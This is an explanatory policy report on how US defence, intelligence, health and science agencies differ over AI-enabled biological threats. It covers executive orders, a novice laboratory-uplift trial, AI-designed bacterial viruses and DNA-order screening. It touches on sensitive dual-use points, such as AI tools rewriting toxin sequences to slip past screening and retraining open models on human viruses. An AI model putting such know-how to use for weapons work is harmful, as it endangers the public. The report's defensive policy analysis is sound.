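# Disagreement within the US government over AI-enabled biological threats

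## The risks, the agencies and how federal policy is made

No single agency of the United States government has ever been responsible for biosecurity, the work of keeping biological materials and knowledge from misuse. The field includes laboratory security, parts of public health and international diplomacy, and several departments each handle part of it, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The country also has no overarching biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties, beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

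AI systems can speed up biological research, and many people who build or study them think they may also make biological weapons easier to build. Defence, intelligence, health, science and commerce officials have not agreed on how serious that danger is, which measures should come first or who should decide. They seldom argue about it in public, so outsiders mostly rely on published mandates, missed deadlines and what unnamed officials tell reporters. A disagreement inferred from a missed deadline is less certain than one that two departments have put in writing. Policy also changes when a new president takes office, even if no department has prevailed over another.

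### Two kinds of tool

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and carry out tasks. Biological design tools are trained on biological data and predict or design proteins, genes or genomes. Sandbrink (2023) argued in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that language models lower the barriers to misuse by letting more people do what experts already can, while design tools let skilled people do what nobody could do before. Policy groups still use this distinction, including the Washington think tank CSIS in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*.

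The worry about language models rests partly on history. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried and failed to make biological weapons with a trained virologist in charge. One hypothesis is that he never grasped the difference between botulinum toxin and the bacterium that makes it. Sandbrink found in 2023 that ChatGPT could readily clear up this kind of confusion. He also cautioned that written advice does little to teach physical laboratory skills, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette. But an expert can put unwritten tweaks to a procedure into words, and perhaps a machine can too. Experiments on uplift (how much more a person achieves with the AI system than with other available resources) have given mixed results.

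The concern about design tools begins with people who are already skilled. Some biologists think that evolution forces natural pathogens to trade ease of spread against severity of disease, and Sandbrink fears that a capable group could design a pathogen that escapes this trade-off. Better design might also make biological weapons more attractive to states. The United States left the ones it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they spoiled quickly and might have harmed its own troops, and a more predictable weapon would weaken that objection. In the nearer term, Sandbrink worried that a tool might rewrite a known toxin so that its genetic sequence no longer resembled the original, and software that looks for resemblances would miss it. He called most of these risks speculative at the time.

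*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes work in which researchers used Evo and Evo 2, models trained on DNA, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers produced 16 viable viruses in the laboratory. According to the paper, nobody has published an AI-designed novel human pathogen that worked in an experiment. The paper stresses that designing a working protein differs from producing a genome, and that a viable organism is still far from a dangerous one, which would also have to spread between people, cause disease and get past the immune system.

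Their review is less reassuring about access. An inventory they cite found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Its compilers examined 57 of the leading tools closely, and 61.5 per cent of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source, so nobody can recall the copies. Leaving dangerous data out of training gives only limited protection. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, but other researchers then retrained it on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest ability to identify variants that evade immunity.

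Chatbots and design tools are also becoming harder to separate. Developers are building chat interfaces into design software so that people without training can operate it, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little research on how much this changes the risk. Language models can also run design software themselves. Chan and colleagues mention that Claude, working on its own, designed protein binders that later worked in laboratory tests. A department therefore has to consider both kinds of tool, even if it worries only about amateurs or only about hostile states.

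### From a file to a test tube

A biological design is a computer file. Someone has to turn it into physical DNA, get the DNA to function in a living system and test the result. Until then, the Congressional Research Service points out, no one knows whether the design is useful or dangerous, because the model's prediction may be wrong. Sandbrink treats DNA synthesis as the natural place for a safeguard, as do Chan and colleagues, which is why so much federal effort has gone into screening DNA orders.

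This obstacle remains, but it is getting smaller. Made-to-order DNA is widely available from commercial suppliers, benchtop machines can produce it on site, and laboratory robots can do some of the handwork. In one set of experiments that Chan and colleagues describe, scripts written by an OpenAI model directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA with the intended sequences. Assembling DNA is routine for a trained biologist and far short of making a weapon, but it involves the skills whose absence has held untrained people back.

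The risk depends as much on who is attempting an attack as on what the tools can do. Researchers at RAND (2026), a policy research organisation, argue that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources, while a well-funded group or a state programme can work around such barriers. Against those better-resourced attackers, it may work better to make an attack require more resources or to raise the odds of getting caught. The two approaches involve different parts of the government. Science and standards officials handle the screening of DNA orders, while investigators and intelligence analysts trace an attack to the people responsible.

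### Who holds which part

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has criticised this division of labour for years and has described the resources for biodefence as inherently fragmented. Biodefence means deterring, detecting, withstanding and responding to biological attack and, in US usage, often natural outbreaks too. In 2020 GAO interviewed officials from the eight agencies on the Biodefense Steering Committee. It recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which then oversaw the national biodefence strategy, work with the other agencies to write down roles, responsibilities and methods of analysis. In 2022 President Biden moved oversight to his National Security Advisor and told the intelligence agencies to track evolving biological threats, as HS Today's *New National Biodefense Strategy Lays Out Steps for Agencies*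 reported. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), at the Energy Department's Livermore laboratory, reports that the White House's central coordinating function has since been stood down.

Sources disagree on how many federal agencies are involved. In *Biodefense Blind Spot*, Nabi (2026) finds fifteen with overlapping authorities under the 2022 strategy, while the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that wants a new biosecurity agency, refers to dozens. ExecutiveGov reported that auditors found the Pentagon did not know the full range of its own biodefence capabilities and gaps, and that its medical intelligence centre lacked formal responsibilities for sharing what it learned. Outside advisers keep proposing new duties for agencies. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*, for example, urges a stronger FBI capacity to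 trace biological incidents and a new Pentagon review of biological threats. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) gives the fullest account of the health agencies.

| Body | Its part of the problem | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Biological weapons threats, vaccine research, medical intelligence | Nabi; ExecutiveGov |
| ODNI and the intelligence agencies | Tracking biological threats; ODNI coordinates the agencies | HS Today |
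| HHS | Public health and medical response. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds research and sets safety guidelines; the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) watches for outbreaks; the preparedness office, ASPR, plans for emergencies | GAO; Nabi |
| Homeland Security | Early warning of biological events and operational response; recent reorganisations broke up parts of this work | Nabi; The Philadelphia Inquirer |
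| Energy | National laboratories, including Livermore, with scientific and security expertise | Center for Global Security Research |
| Agriculture | Crops and livestock; runs the Select Agent Program with HHS | Nabi; GAO |
| Commerce | Its standards institute, NIST, writes DNA screening standards and houses CAISI, which tests AI models; another bureau controls exports | Congressional Research Service; Nabi; Federation of American Scientists |
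| FBI | Investigating biological incidents and identifying those responsible | Atlantic Council |
| OSTP (White House science office) | Drafting government-wide policy on dangerous research and DNA screening | Congressional Research Service |
| National Security Council | Bringing departments to a common policy; its head oversaw the 2022 strategy | HS Today |

Each of these bodies views the problem in terms of its own powers. The Federation of American Scientists calls this the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys where the light is. NIH's safety guidelines apply to institutions that receive federal funding. Export controls cover only things that might be exported. US measures under the Biological Weapons Convention focus on states and the intention to make weapons, so they miss civilian research that could also be used to make them.

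The Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC runs with an Agriculture Department inspection service, has legal force, but only over the possession, use and transfer of listed agents. Neither the NIH guidelines nor the select agent rules bind a company that pays for its own research and modifies a virus that is not on the list. A novel agent designed with AI could easily fall into the same gap, since the list cannot include an agent that does not exist yet.

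The Federation is proposing an agency, so it has reason to describe the gap as large, but the Congressional Research Service, which proposes nothing, describes the same mixture of law, guidance and self-governance. The existing system does respond to criticism, at least in part. By December 2025, agencies had carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations GAO had made over the past decade on the safety and security of pathogen research. They had not yet met GAO's repeated call for one body to assess the combined risk from high-containment laboratories.

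### Orders, grants, rules and laws

With no general statute, presidents have made much of their biosecurity policy with instruments that a successor can undo. The most visible is the executive order, a written directive to officials of the executive branch. A valid order has the force of law, but a new president can revoke it immediately. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes three reversals of policy on union notices in federal contracting. George H. W. Bush issued an order in 1992, Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush's in 2009. President Trump, on returning to office, revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had called for stronger biological safeguards. An order may also fail to achieve its aim. Obama ordered the first step towards closing the Guantánamo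 Bay detention facility in his first week, and it was still open when the report was written.

Policy statements and guidance are at least as fragile. They generally lack the force of law, and a new administration can withdraw them with little procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *With the Stroke of a Pen* (2016). The government can make them enforceable by requiring compliance as a condition of federal funding. Universities that want grants then have to accept the terms, but companies that don't seek federal money can ignore them. The condition also lasts only as long as officials keep writing it into awards.

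Regulations last longer. An agency issues them under powers that Congress has delegated, usually after publishing a proposal and taking public comments, and they bind people whether or not they receive federal money. To repeal a regulation, the agency normally has to repeat that procedure and give a reasoned explanation that can survive a challenge in court, so repeal can take a long time even if a president orders it on the first day in office.

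Legislation is the most durable of the four instruments because only Congress can repeal a statute. That durability is a drawback when technology changes quickly. A list of dangerous sequences fixed in law would stay in force after the president who signed it left office, and might still be in force when it was no longer useful. Legislators can reduce this problem by delegating the technical detail to an agency, but they then have to decide which agency.

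### Executive Order 14292

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order behind most current policy in this area, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). A Biden-era policy on hazardous biological research was due to take effect the next day, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Trump gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace that policy and 90 days to do the same for the 2024 framework on synthesis screening, which means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA and the customers who place them.

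The order mainly targets "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more able to cause disease or to spread, and that could have significant consequences for society. The definition lists seven outcomes, including defeating a vaccine, resisting treatment, infecting new hosts and recreating an extinct agent. The government enforces the order through grants. Every federal life-science award must make compliance material to the government's decision to pay, wording that points to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained by false claims. An institution that does not comply can lose its current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

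The president also acknowledged the legal gap by giving OSTP 180 days to produce a strategy for dangerous research done without federal money and to propose legislation wherever the government lacked the authority to act. LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB4729* (2025), which a House member introduced that July, would write the order into statute so that a later president could not revoke it alone.

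The order does not mention artificial intelligence, but it matters here because its two replacement policies govern the points at which a computer-generated design becomes a physical thing. It formally makes OSTP responsible for writing the policies, in coordination with the national security adviser and the relevant agencies. For the immediate halt to funding, OSTP had to coordinate with the budget office and the national security adviser but only to consult HHS, whose agency NIH then had to suspend the grants. The dangerous-research policy came out in July 2026, roughly ten months late, and the DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026, roughly fifteen months late.

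### Four kinds of agreement

Calls for a federal "consensus" on AI and biology conflate four things that can exist separately. The cases from 2023 to 2026 are easier to judge when these four are considered individually.

Outside experts also disagree about what the tools can do, who might misuse them and how likely harm is. *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, written by former policymakers for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense at the Atlantic Council, says that language models can already give meaningful guidance across the process of engineering a pathogen. Crystal Grant, a researcher at the Council on Strategic Risks, told the Post that "the ultimate fears are a ways out." The two positions are compatible, but they would lead a budget officer to different conclusions.

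Two departments can accept the same estimate of a risk and still rank it differently against their other work. The White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) treats natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks together. Nabi argues that this lets pandemic preparedness crowd out work on engineered weapons, such as monitoring DNA orders or tracing an attacker. He is probably right that disease surveillance in clinics will not catch a suspicious DNA order. But a vaccine platform is useful against both natural and engineered outbreaks, so the two missions do not always compete.

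Officials who agree on both the estimate and the ranking can still disagree about which policy to use. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has this kind of disagreement with Executive Order 14292. *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, published by NTI, welcomes the aim of preventing misuse but warns that the order threatens research the country needs for its defence. A White House official likewise called the Biden-era DNA screening policy inadequate and technically limited, though the administration says it wants the same protection. The official's criticism reflects a difference between administrations and isn't evidence of a dispute between agencies.

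The last kind is agreement on who decides. Departments that agree on everything else can keep meeting indefinitely if they haven't settled this. Once they have, one office can set a common rule even if others dislike it, though the other three disagreements remain. Executive Order 14292 named OSTP as the drafter from the start, but the DNA screening policy still came fifteen months late. The delay could have come from a dispute over the measure or from the White House having very few staff left to write the policy.

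## Why defence, intelligence and health agencies rank the threat differently

The departments have roughly the same limited public evidence about AI and biological weapons. One large experiment measured what beginners can do in a laboratory with a chatbot. Specialists have used AI to design working viruses, though only ones that infect bacteria. AI companies publish ratings of their own models. None of this measures the chance of an attack, so officials have to make assumptions about who might attack and what else could go wrong, and those assumptions tend to follow from their jobs.

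### What the evidence can and cannot show

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the experiment on beginners in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and split them at random into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks, which together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

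Hardly anyone finished all three tasks in the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent), a difference well within the range of chance. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the language model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with language models also tended to get further before they gave up or ran out of time, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

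Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that a language model multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the model could have slightly reduced that chance, left it unchanged or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small for its headline figures to prove that chatbots do not help. The researchers had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the language model group to finish the core sequence. So few did that, by their later calculation, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial does make a very large effect unlikely, at least for the models and users tested.

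The researchers also made the study easier than a real attempt by supplying the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and by simplifying some of the tasks. But other conditions made it harder, since participants got only four hours of training in how to use the models and could not ask a human expert anything. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the work, although Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design.

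The trial's biggest limitation is the age of its models. The newest came out in August 2025, and developers have released several stronger generations since, so officials who cite the trial as evidence about the models on sale today are extrapolating. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools built for biology make fewer of the errors that held participants back.

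The working bacterial viruses designed with the Evo models are evidence of what specialists can do. Nabi reports that in March 2025 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that AI systems did not model biological interactions well enough to design a self-replicating pathogen from scratch. The later Evo result weakens that conclusion for viruses that infect bacteria, but it does not show whether the same method would work for a virus that infects people. Newer models may do better, but higher scores in computer tests would not settle that question either. Some biologists regard the work mainly as good news. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a March workshop at the Livermore laboratory, lists the design of bacterial viruses among the advances that optimists there celebrated.

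The companies' ratings are more alarming. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its strictest safeguards to date because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it expected its upcoming models to reach "high" capability in biology. Nabi reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, and describes such results as "measured capabilities on concrete technical tasks."

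That is fair for the virology score but not for the ratings. A company that takes precautions because it cannot rule something out has not shown that it is possible. Hong and colleagues also gave novices Claude Opus 4 and o3, among other models, and these novices completed the core sequence no more often than people with a search engine. This result is compatible with the virology score, because experts write the test questions, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. A trained biologist might get much more out of the same models, but the trial didn't test this.

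By 2026 companies were tying safeguards to their own capability thresholds. The Livermore participants cited OpenAI's framework, under which a high enough score can trigger expert testing, closer monitoring and tighter access. They also wanted government-led testing, since otherwise each company evaluates its own models. A rating applies to one model at one time, so officials cannot use the 2025 ratings to judge whether the latest system is more dangerous or better protected.

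### Health agencies and the next outbreak

For a health official, a deliberate attack is one of several possible causes of an outbreak, and the others are real risks. Participants at the Livermore workshop agreed that there will be more pandemics. They thought the risk of animal diseases spreading to people was growing as settlements expanded into wildlife habitats, and that AI and cheaper biotechnology were adding to the risk of accidental and deliberate releases.

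Buchanan and colleagues write that public health institutions prioritise population health, routine services and public trust, while security institutions concentrate on adversaries, deterrence and crises. Their summary does not name the people who drew this contrast, and the contrast is not an official HHS ranking. The responsibilities and budgets of health agencies suggest that they rank AI-enabled attacks below natural disease, but this is an inference.

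Budgets suggest that the agencies have different priorities, but spending is a poor measure of how worried officials are. Nabi puts federal spending on pandemic preparedness in the 2024 fiscal year at about $20 billion across HHS and its agencies, mostly for vaccine platforms, clinical trials and disease surveillance. Vaccine trials cost far more than watching for suspicious DNA orders, so a department could consider both equally important and still spend a hundred times as much on the trials.

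Health officials also have a practical reason to avoid talking about weapons. Many Americans distrust vaccines and public health advice, and workshop participants noted that communities react badly when people they see as outsiders tell them what to do in an emergency. Presenting disease surveillance as a security programme could make people less willing to take part in it. Officials who avoid security language may still take the AI risk seriously.

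### Defence planners and hostile states

The Pentagon's public statements are mostly about governments that might use biological weapons. On March 12, 2026, Robert Kadlec, who runs its policy on chemical and biological defence, told more than 100 senior leaders that "those who employ biological weapons will regret their choice." Tune (2026) reported the speech in *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*, written for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction for the Pentagon. Kadlec wants to supply troops with better disease surveillance, AI-driven detection and medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests), starting in the Indo-Pacific. The choice of region suggests he is thinking of China and North Korea.

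He also wants to use AI and high-performance computing for attribution, which means identifying who was behind an attack. Attribution matters much more to defence planners than to doctors. A government can deter an attacker by denial, using vaccines and protective equipment to convince him that the attack will fail, or by threatening punishment, which requires knowing who he is.

The event introduced *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026), a study by INSS, the research institute of the National Defense University. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency sponsored the study. *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026), a later commentary from the same institute, argues that denial is necessary but insufficient. A state can hide a weapons programme inside legitimate science, and the effects of an attack may be delayed or hard to tell from natural disease.

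People at the Livermore workshop, held the week after Kadlec's speech, saw this as a change in Pentagon thinking. According to Buchanan and colleagues, officials two years earlier had shown little concern about whether US deterrence worked against biological weapons. They relied on "integrated deterrence", the promise of a response from the whole government, and on the strong taboo against using disease as a weapon. By 2026 the Pentagon was showing renewed interest in a strategy designed for the features of biological attack, above all the expectation that an attacker would act covertly. Participants believed that most of the necessary technology existed but that nobody had assembled it into a working defence. The participants are unnamed, but Kadlec's public remarks support their account.

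Other evidence makes the change look smaller. Participants at the same workshop pointed out that neither the National Security Strategy nor the National Defense Strategy of 2025 mentions biological threats. They took this to mean that the administration was content with the strategies written after Covid-19, including the Pentagon's Biodefense Posture Review, which Tune says is due for an update. A less generous reading is that biological weapons were not a priority. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), two veteran weapons-policy analysts writing in a private capacity, add in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that the Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has stayed largely flat for 20 years, regardless of the strategy in force.

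AI appears in the Pentagon's plans chiefly as a means of defence. Several people at the workshop thought it might be the only way to keep up with faster biological threats, because it could shorten the time it takes to recognise an unfamiliar agent, trace it and develop a treatment. Industry participants complained that classification rules keep them from the data they need for this work, and said that companies will not commit at scale until the government shows it intends to keep buying. A defence official can therefore rank biological weapons among the top threats and still worry very little about chatbots. The novice trial has almost no bearing on the threat from a hostile state, because such a state can hire virologists.

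Biological design tools are more relevant to such a state. An article in War on the Rocks quotes a Chinese officer, Colonel Guo, who wrote that biotechnology would let militaries design agents whose injuries "might be limited to a specific gene sequence." Military theorists often describe weapons that are never built, and the Livermore participants called future scenarios of this kind highly speculative. They recalled a 2020 Chinese defence paper that denied any interest in offensive biological weapons, but disagreed about how to interpret Beijing's silence since.

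Giordano (2026), in *The Recent Rash of Biotechnology Risks*, sees the barriers falling for less capable actors too. His examples include the discovery of thousands of vials and other laboratory materials in Reedley, California, at a site not approved for biomedical work. The discovery shows poor oversight of private laboratories, but it doesn't involve AI and is weak evidence that weapons have become easier to make.

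### Intelligence analysts and the missing attacker

In intelligence work, a threat requires an actor with both the capability and the intent to do harm. The workshop participants used the same definition, and on that basis the field had "a clearer sense of risk and danger than of extant threat."

The Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), published in March, covers AI and biological weapons in separate sections. The AI section is mostly about competition with China and military uses. It comes closest to AI-enabled biological threats when it notes that AI has the potential to "aid in weapons and systems design." The section on weapons of mass destruction warns that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats" or to accidental releases. It lists bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genomic editing. Bioinformatics, the computer analysis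 of biological data, is close to AI, but the section does not mention AI itself, although the Department of Homeland Security had published a report on AI and weapons of mass destruction in 2024.

INSS opens its deterrence study with a passage from an earlier annual assessment that lists the same four technologies and says they "could enable development of novel biological threats." The public wording barely changed between the two editions, despite the advances in AI.

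The Intelligence Community is more definite about states. It judges that China, North Korea and Russia probably have the knowledge and capability to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins. It also judges that most countries with chemical or biological weapons programmes have developed the weapons for tactical purposes such as targeted killings, though some have recently pursued larger battlefield capabilities. Before the 2026 war, Iran still intended to research biological agents for offensive use.

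The assessment identifies lone attackers based in the United States as the most likely terrorist threat at home. Its examples are the New Orleans attack, which killed 15 people, and one in which a teenager rammed a police car with a stolen vehicle and tried to stab the officer. Its discussion of terrorism does not mention biological weapons. Lone attackers are the people a language model might help most, but analysts have seen them use cars and knives.

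None of this shows that the intelligence agencies consider AI-enabled biological attack unlikely. The annual assessment concentrates on the most direct threats of the coming year, and the agencies offer policymakers further information in classified settings. A danger that is improbable in any single year and has no known group behind it fits badly into such a document.

Workshop participants attributed the lack of attackers to how poorly biological weapons suit most terrorists. A political group wants people to see an attack and know who did it, but disease is slow, ambiguous and hard to claim credit for. Apocalyptic groups may have the motive, but they are few and small. One participant counted a single success among them, the 1984 attack by the Rajneeshee movement in Oregon. The participants doubted that AI would change this soon, because an attacker also has to store, transport and deliver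 the agent. They expected the threat to stay relatively low.

Relying so heavily on intent has a weakness. People seldom plan what they believe to be impossible, so the number of groups that want biological weapons today partly reflects how hard the weapons are to make. If AI made them noticeably easier to make, some groups might become interested, and analysts could find out late. But few past cases support this worry, and Arnold and Mauroni think Washington habitually lets imagined superweapons crowd out the weapons people actually use. They accept that concerns about language models may be valid, but they want a proper threat assessment before those concerns displace existing priorities.

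On June 12, 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) claimed to have found a secret network of 120 US-funded laboratories around the world, 40 of them in Ukraine. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, accused ODNI's director, Tulsi Gabbard, of echoing Russian disinformation. Kadlec's deterrence plan relies on Cooperative Threat Reduction, a Pentagon programme that the Livermore participants had described as a target of Russian and Chinese disinformation about US biological weapons. If ODNI's list included laboratories that the programme supports, ODNI and Kadlec's office publicly disagreed over whether such work reduces the danger or adds to it. This is an inference from their public positions, and the disagreement has little to do with AI.

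### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that an AI-assisted attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million people, and that natural outbreaks kill 20,000 people every year. These figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose an AI-enabled biological attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million people, while natural outbreaks kill 20,000 people a year. A health official who ranks threats by expected deaths puts the outbreaks first, because the attack averages 10,000 deaths a year. A defence planner who prepares for the worst case puts the attack first, because it could kill 10 million people. An intelligence analyst looks for someone who intends to carry out the attack. If there is no sign of anyone, the analyst ranks it below threats from known actors, however many people it might kill. The analyst does not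 rank natural outbreaks, because no one intends them.

Now let the chance of an attack rise tenfold, to 1 in 100 a year.

| Way of ranking | Attack at 1 in 1,000 a year | Attack at 1 in 100 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 10,000 against 20,000: outbreaks first | 100,000 against 20,000: attack first |
| Worst case | 10 million against 20,000: attack first | No change |
| Evidence of intent | No known attacker: attack ranks low | No change, unless a new attacker is the reason for the higher chance |

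Only the ranking by expected deaths changes. The attack moves above outbreaks once its yearly chance passes 1 in 500, double the starting figure. Multiplying the attack's 10,000 expected deaths by the trial's central estimate of 1.42 gives 14,200, which leaves outbreaks first. Multiplying by the upper end of the interval, 2.62, gives 26,200, which puts the attack first. This calculation is only illustrative, because helping a novice with one laboratory task is very different from raising the yearly chance of an attack by the same factor. But it suggests that people who rank by expected deaths have the most reason to want a larger trial with newer models, since the result might change their ranking. A worst-case planner would not need the result, and an analyst would still be looking for an attacker.

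A health official could fairly object that the example is biased, since natural pandemics can also kill millions. If 20,000 is an average of many quiet years and one terrible one, natural outbreaks might rank first in the worst case as well as on average. The defence planner could reply that averages encourage complacency. If the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, the chance of no attack in 30 years is about 97 per cent, so an official who ignored the danger for an entire career would usually appear to have been right.

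### One system for pandemics and weapons, or two

The 2022 National Biodefense Strategy largely avoided ranking the threats by covering outbreaks of every origin. It set common targets, which Nabi lists as tests for a new pathogen within 30 days, repurposed drugs within 90 and vaccines within 100. Participants at the Livermore workshop noted in March 2026 that the strategy was still in force.

Nabi thinks this made sense until AI enabled attackers to design pathogens that evade the defences. An engineered pathogen, unlike a natural one, might be designed to defeat a particular test or drug. The CDC's genetic surveillance looks for variants of known pathogens in patient samples, so it could miss a sequence with no known relatives. A natural outbreak also has no culprit to find. The Livermore participants agreed with him on this last point, observing that tracing an outbreak's origin requires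 different methods from deciding how to protect people.

Arnold and Mauroni also want a firmer line between weapons defence and work on natural disease, but for nearly the opposite reason. They complain that loose use of the word "biothreat" lets the Pentagon spend weapons-defence money on natural disease. They would not spend that money on AI scenarios either, and point instead to Russia's use of chloropicrin, a chemical agent, in Ukraine and to the Chinese military's rethinking of biological warfare. If the government separated the two missions, Nabi and these analysts would disagree about what the weapons-defence mission should do.

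One argument for treating natural and deliberate outbreaks together is that nobody knows the cause in the first days. Buchanan and colleagues describe how a biological attack might first appear as an unexplained cluster of illness or unusual losses on farms. The same clinics and laboratories would see the patients whether the outbreak came from a bat or a hostile state. Even if sequencing software failed to recognise an engineered virus, doctors would notice people falling ill, though perhaps late, so Nabi overstates how much a health system would miss.

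A detection system built only for attacks would sit idle nearly all the time, and the workshop participants thought that people are unlikely to trust it or operate it properly in an emergency if they never use it otherwise. They also argued that good public health is a form of deterrence by denial, because an enemy gains less from releasing a disease if the country can find it quickly and treat it. On that view, cutting civilian health programmes weakens defence even if the Pentagon's budget is untouched.

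Kadlec's work on the origins of Covid-19 may be one reason he doesn't sharply separate health from security. His 2025 study, which is on the workshop's reading list (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026), drew attention to high-containment laboratory work tied to military or state priorities.

The workshop participants did not recommend a full merger, which they said would probably be counterproductive. Treating public health as a security matter can erode trust and leave security agencies with tasks they were not designed for. The armed forces already become the default responder when civilian capacity runs out. The participants preferred parallel systems that coordinate closely, with steady funding for the civilian side. Most favoured a White House coordinating office with authority over budgets, but some feared that pooling funds would weaken biodefence without settling the competition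 for money between work on natural and deliberate threats.

That competition may be less severe than Nabi suggests. He contrasts the $20 billion for pandemics with a proposed 35 per cent budget cut at CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, but does not show that one caused the other. The experts he cites want at least $8 million to $10 million a year for AI safety work at NIST, CAISI's parent institute. Ten million dollars is 0.05 per cent of the pandemic figure, so the government could pay for it without cutting any vaccine programme. For larger biodefence projects, agencies would have to request dedicated money in their own budgets, and some Livermore participants doubted they would do so promptly or consistently.

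## The 2023–2024 studies: one question divided among departments

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long directive on AI. A short part of it addressed the risk that someone might use AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, "with a particular focus on biological weapons." Biden divided the question among three departments. Homeland Security examined all four types of weapon, Defense commissioned a study limited to biology, and Energy worked separately on nuclear and radiological threats.

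### How the order divided the work

The executive order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop any of these weapons, and how AI might help counter them. He had to consult the Energy Department and OSTP, then tell the president which types of model were dangerous and how to regulate or oversee them.

The Secretary of Defense had 120 days to sign a contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for a study, but Biden set no deadline for the study itself. It had to cover how AI could increase biosecurity risks, how it could reduce them, and what might happen if developers trained models on biological data that the government owns or pays for. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the last question mattered because the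 government owns, funds or supports some of the largest collections of DNA sequences and protein structures.

Biden named HHS in neither assignment, though he did name it in the next part of the order, which led to the 2024 framework on DNA screening. Homeland Security circulated its findings around the government, so the omission doesn't prove that anyone shut HHS out. Still, HHS was the department most likely to compare an attack with a natural outbreak, and it had no formal role in either study.

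Biden told the Commerce Department to require the developers of the most powerful models to hand over the results of their safety tests, including tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to build biological weapons. Commerce, which was writing neither study, was therefore due to receive some of the best evidence about language models.

The origin of Energy's report is less clear. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, told FedScoop (*DHS official*) that Energy had a parallel assignment on nuclear threats and that her office had left that subject to Energy. The order's section on AI safety contains no such assignment, though it requires Energy to build tools for testing whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The request may have come through another channel. An Energy spokesperson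 told FedScoop in spring 2024 that work on the report was "ongoing." The project was classified, so outsiders could not compare the report's reasoning with that of the other two.

### What Homeland Security reported

The department announced the submission of the report on April 29, almost exactly on time (DHS, 2024). At first it released only a fact sheet to the public. The full 24-page report came out on June 21, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Callahan told the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that her office had talked to all the major language model developers, as well as foreign allies, trade associations, think tanks and academics.

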